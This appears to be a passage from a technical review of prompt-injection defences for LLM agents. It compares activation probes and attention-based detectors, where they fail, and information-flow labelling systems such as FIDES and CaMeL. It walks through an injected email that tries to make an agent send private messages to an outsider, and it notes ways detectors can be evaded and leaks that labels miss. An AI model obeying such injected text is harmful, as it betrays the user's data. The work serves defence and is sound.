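| Test | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained, familiar | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
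| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe detects something about the injection, since it still ranks most attacks above their clean counterparts. But its default threshold is almost useless, because the probe then flags nearly everything at the moments when attacks usually occur. Retraining removes most of these false alarms but makes the probe miss many unformatted attacks in new applications.

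Much of the problem is also hard to see at a strict threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag only 1% of a new application's normal tool outputs, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the retrained probe caught 74%. So the shortcut inflates a probe's apparent quality more than it harms detection when the threshold is well chosen.

A simple text filter that only counted words in the latest tool output distinguished attacks from clean twins at least as well as the retrained probe. Its threshold transferred poorly to new applications, where the filter caught 38% of successful attacks and the probe caught 82%. Hidden states may therefore make a detector easier to transfer, but much of what it detects is visible in the text. The comparison may also overstate how well both detectors work in familiar applications, because AgentDojo reuses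 the same attacker's account in each application.

### Signals for successful and unsuccessful attacks

Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on the same prompts, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two models. PIShield is a linear probe for injected text, and J-Lens translates hidden states into words the model might be about to use. Attention Tracker measures whether attention shifts from the user's task to the external text. The other two signals are adapted from the role probe and the exposure probe. The table gives AUROC against the harmless inputs, separately for attacks the model followed and attacks that failed.

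| Signal | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens are better at detecting attacks that fail. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to recognize and to refuse. These detectors are therefore most likely to miss successful attacks, which matter most to a security team. The other three do better on successful attacks, perhaps because they measure something closer to the text's influence on the answer.

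However, the successful and failed attacks were different texts, so wording could explain part of the gap. Gupta and Tembey rewrote some failed attacks until they worked, and these rewritten attacks make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen. Attention Tracker's gap is about the same in both models, so the rewriting probably doesn't explain that gap. The rewriting could explain some of the exposure probe's much larger gap in Gemma.

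A more direct way to detect compromise is to train a probe on whether attacks succeed. Gupta and Tembey cite BASIS, another 2026 system, whose injection detector found injections perfectly but predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on the attacks' outcomes reached 0.953.

### Attention as a detector

Attention Tracker's good result doesn't carry over to long agent conversations. For each attention head, it calculates

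focus = A(user's task) / [A(user's task) + A(external text)],

where A is the total attention that the last token pays to that part of the prompt. It then averages this score over heads whose focus fell during attacks in its training data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found an average AUROC of 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, barely better than guessing.

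One reason is that attention doesn't always shift in the expected direction. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of heads paid relatively more attention to the user's task when an AgentDojo injection was present, and Attention Tracker discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee's classifier, AttnDA, instead gives every head a positive or negative weight. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo when they trained it on other AgentDojo examples, but at most 0.65 when they trained it on a different dataset. They had only 51 AgentDojo examples, so these figures are rough.

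The focus score also needs the application to mark which tokens are external. It relies on raw attention weights, which misrepresented mixing in BERT. An attacker who knows how one of these detectors works can optimize inputs to evade it.

### Following an email through information-flow labels

The application made the tool call that fetched the text, so it can record the text's source instead of inferring it. It can store the source as a label outside the token stream, which Bhattarai and Vu consider necessary for a deterministic guarantee. Information-flow control is an old computer security method for tracking how such labels pass from data to everything derived from that data.

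Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply information-flow control to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. In the simplest version, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from both is untrusted, which they write as T ⊔ U = U.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to send private messages to an outsider.

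1. The application labels the user's request T.
2. The email tool returns the messages, and the application labels their contents U.
3. The model reads the request and the emails together, so the conversation becomes U.
4. The model proposes to send a message, and this proposal inherits the label U.
5. The policy allows messages to be sent only when the decision to send them is T, so the application blocks the call.

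This stops the attack without detecting it. But the application would also block the summary the user wanted, even if every email were harmless.

The labels spread this widely because nobody can reliably separate the parts of a model's output that the emails influenced from the parts they didn't. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the combined label of everything the model read:

label(output) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ).

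The injectivity results suggest that this is literally correct, since almost any change to an email changes the output probabilities at least slightly. Most of these changes make no practical difference, but the label doesn't show which ones do. Costa and colleagues mention a less conservative method that estimates which messages mattered and regenerates the answer from those alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model didn't read the other messages while generating it.

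Labels can also protect confidentiality. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

To let the agent finish such tasks, the application can keep the emails from the model that makes decisions. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools without ever seeing untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools.

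Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, stores the emails in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner calls the quarantined model to summarize that variable, and the application stores the summary in a second variable. The planner then calls the messaging tool with the manager's address and the second variable's name. The decision to send and the recipient are both T and the message is U, a combination the policy permits. An injection can still corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient or start another tool call.

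CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), uses a stricter version of this pattern. Its planner writes a program for the whole task before it sees any tool results, so it needs each tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

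Some plans depend on what an email says. If the user wants the agent to create a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the planner needs to know whether one does. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no. An attacker who controls that answer controls one bit, which is too little to carry a new instruction. The attacker could still choose the date and guest list, though, because those would come from the email.

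Newer systems relax the separation in other ways. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also lets the model that reads untrusted text call tools, but uses labels to restrict which calls it can make. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

### Security and utility

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without label checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES still carried out 21, because its planner can choose to open a variable and read the untrusted text. With the checks, neither agent carried out any, not counting cases that the benchmark had misjudged or the policy allowed.

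However, the labels matched the test unusually well. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack in the benchmark could come through a field they had overlooked. Developers of a real application don't have a list of the fields that attacks will use.

The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

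| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovers some of the loss, but FIDES still completes far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Part of the remaining loss comes from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

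CaMeL also trades utility for security. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version on AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and kept the attack success rate low. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but again lost much of its utility. With the checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against an agent using MiMo-v2.5. Separating CaMeL's two models therefore isn't enough to stop injections without rules for what untrusted data may do.

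The same paper reports near-perfect security with no loss of utility for its own system, RANDORI. So the loss of utility depends on a defence's design and policy as well as on its use of labels.

### Asking a person

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much labels reduce an agent's performance. In that comparison, a blocked action counts as a failure for the protected agent, while the unprotected agent acts without approval. But many products already ask the user to approve every consequential action. With labels, they can ask only when untrusted text may have affected the decision.

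PRUDENTIA's developers compared it with other agents on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent that needs approval for each consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without asking anyone, while FIDES completed 50.1% and PRUDENTIA completed 59.1%. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES but gives the planner access to the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that won't be blocked.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse an email, which changes its label to trusted. If the email lists ten jobs, this takes one approval instead of ten. But one careless approval can then authorize everything in the email. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will stop malicious actions, although they acknowledge that frequent requests can lead users to approve them without thinking.

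Labels work best when the agent doesn't need to read the untrusted text. In WASP, a set of attacks on web-browsing agents, the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post. PRUDENTIA hid all user-written content, blocked every attack and needed no approvals. With GPT-4o on the simulated Reddit site, it also completed more tasks than the unprotected agent (55.6% compared with 36.1%) because the injections no longer diverted the planner.

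### What the labels leave open

FIDES tracks data that passes directly from one step to another, but not information revealed by which steps the agent takes. If an agent sends a routine message only when a secret document says "yes", the message reveals the answer without containing any text from the document. Costa and colleagues think a rule against all such leaks would be too restrictive, because it would block most tool calls after the agent has read anything secret.

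Some actions are also hard to classify when the source is known. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which blocked every AgentDojo injection except one. In that case, the user asked for hotel A, and an injected review recommended hotel B. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the review, and the benchmark counted the mention of hotel B as a successful attack. The policy allowed the quotation because users may want to read reviews.

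A harder case arises when the user asks an agent to open an untrusted file and follow the instructions in it. CaMeL excludes this case from its threat model. FIDES blocks many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, including legitimate payments, because a correct label for the file doesn't show how much authority the user meant to give the file.
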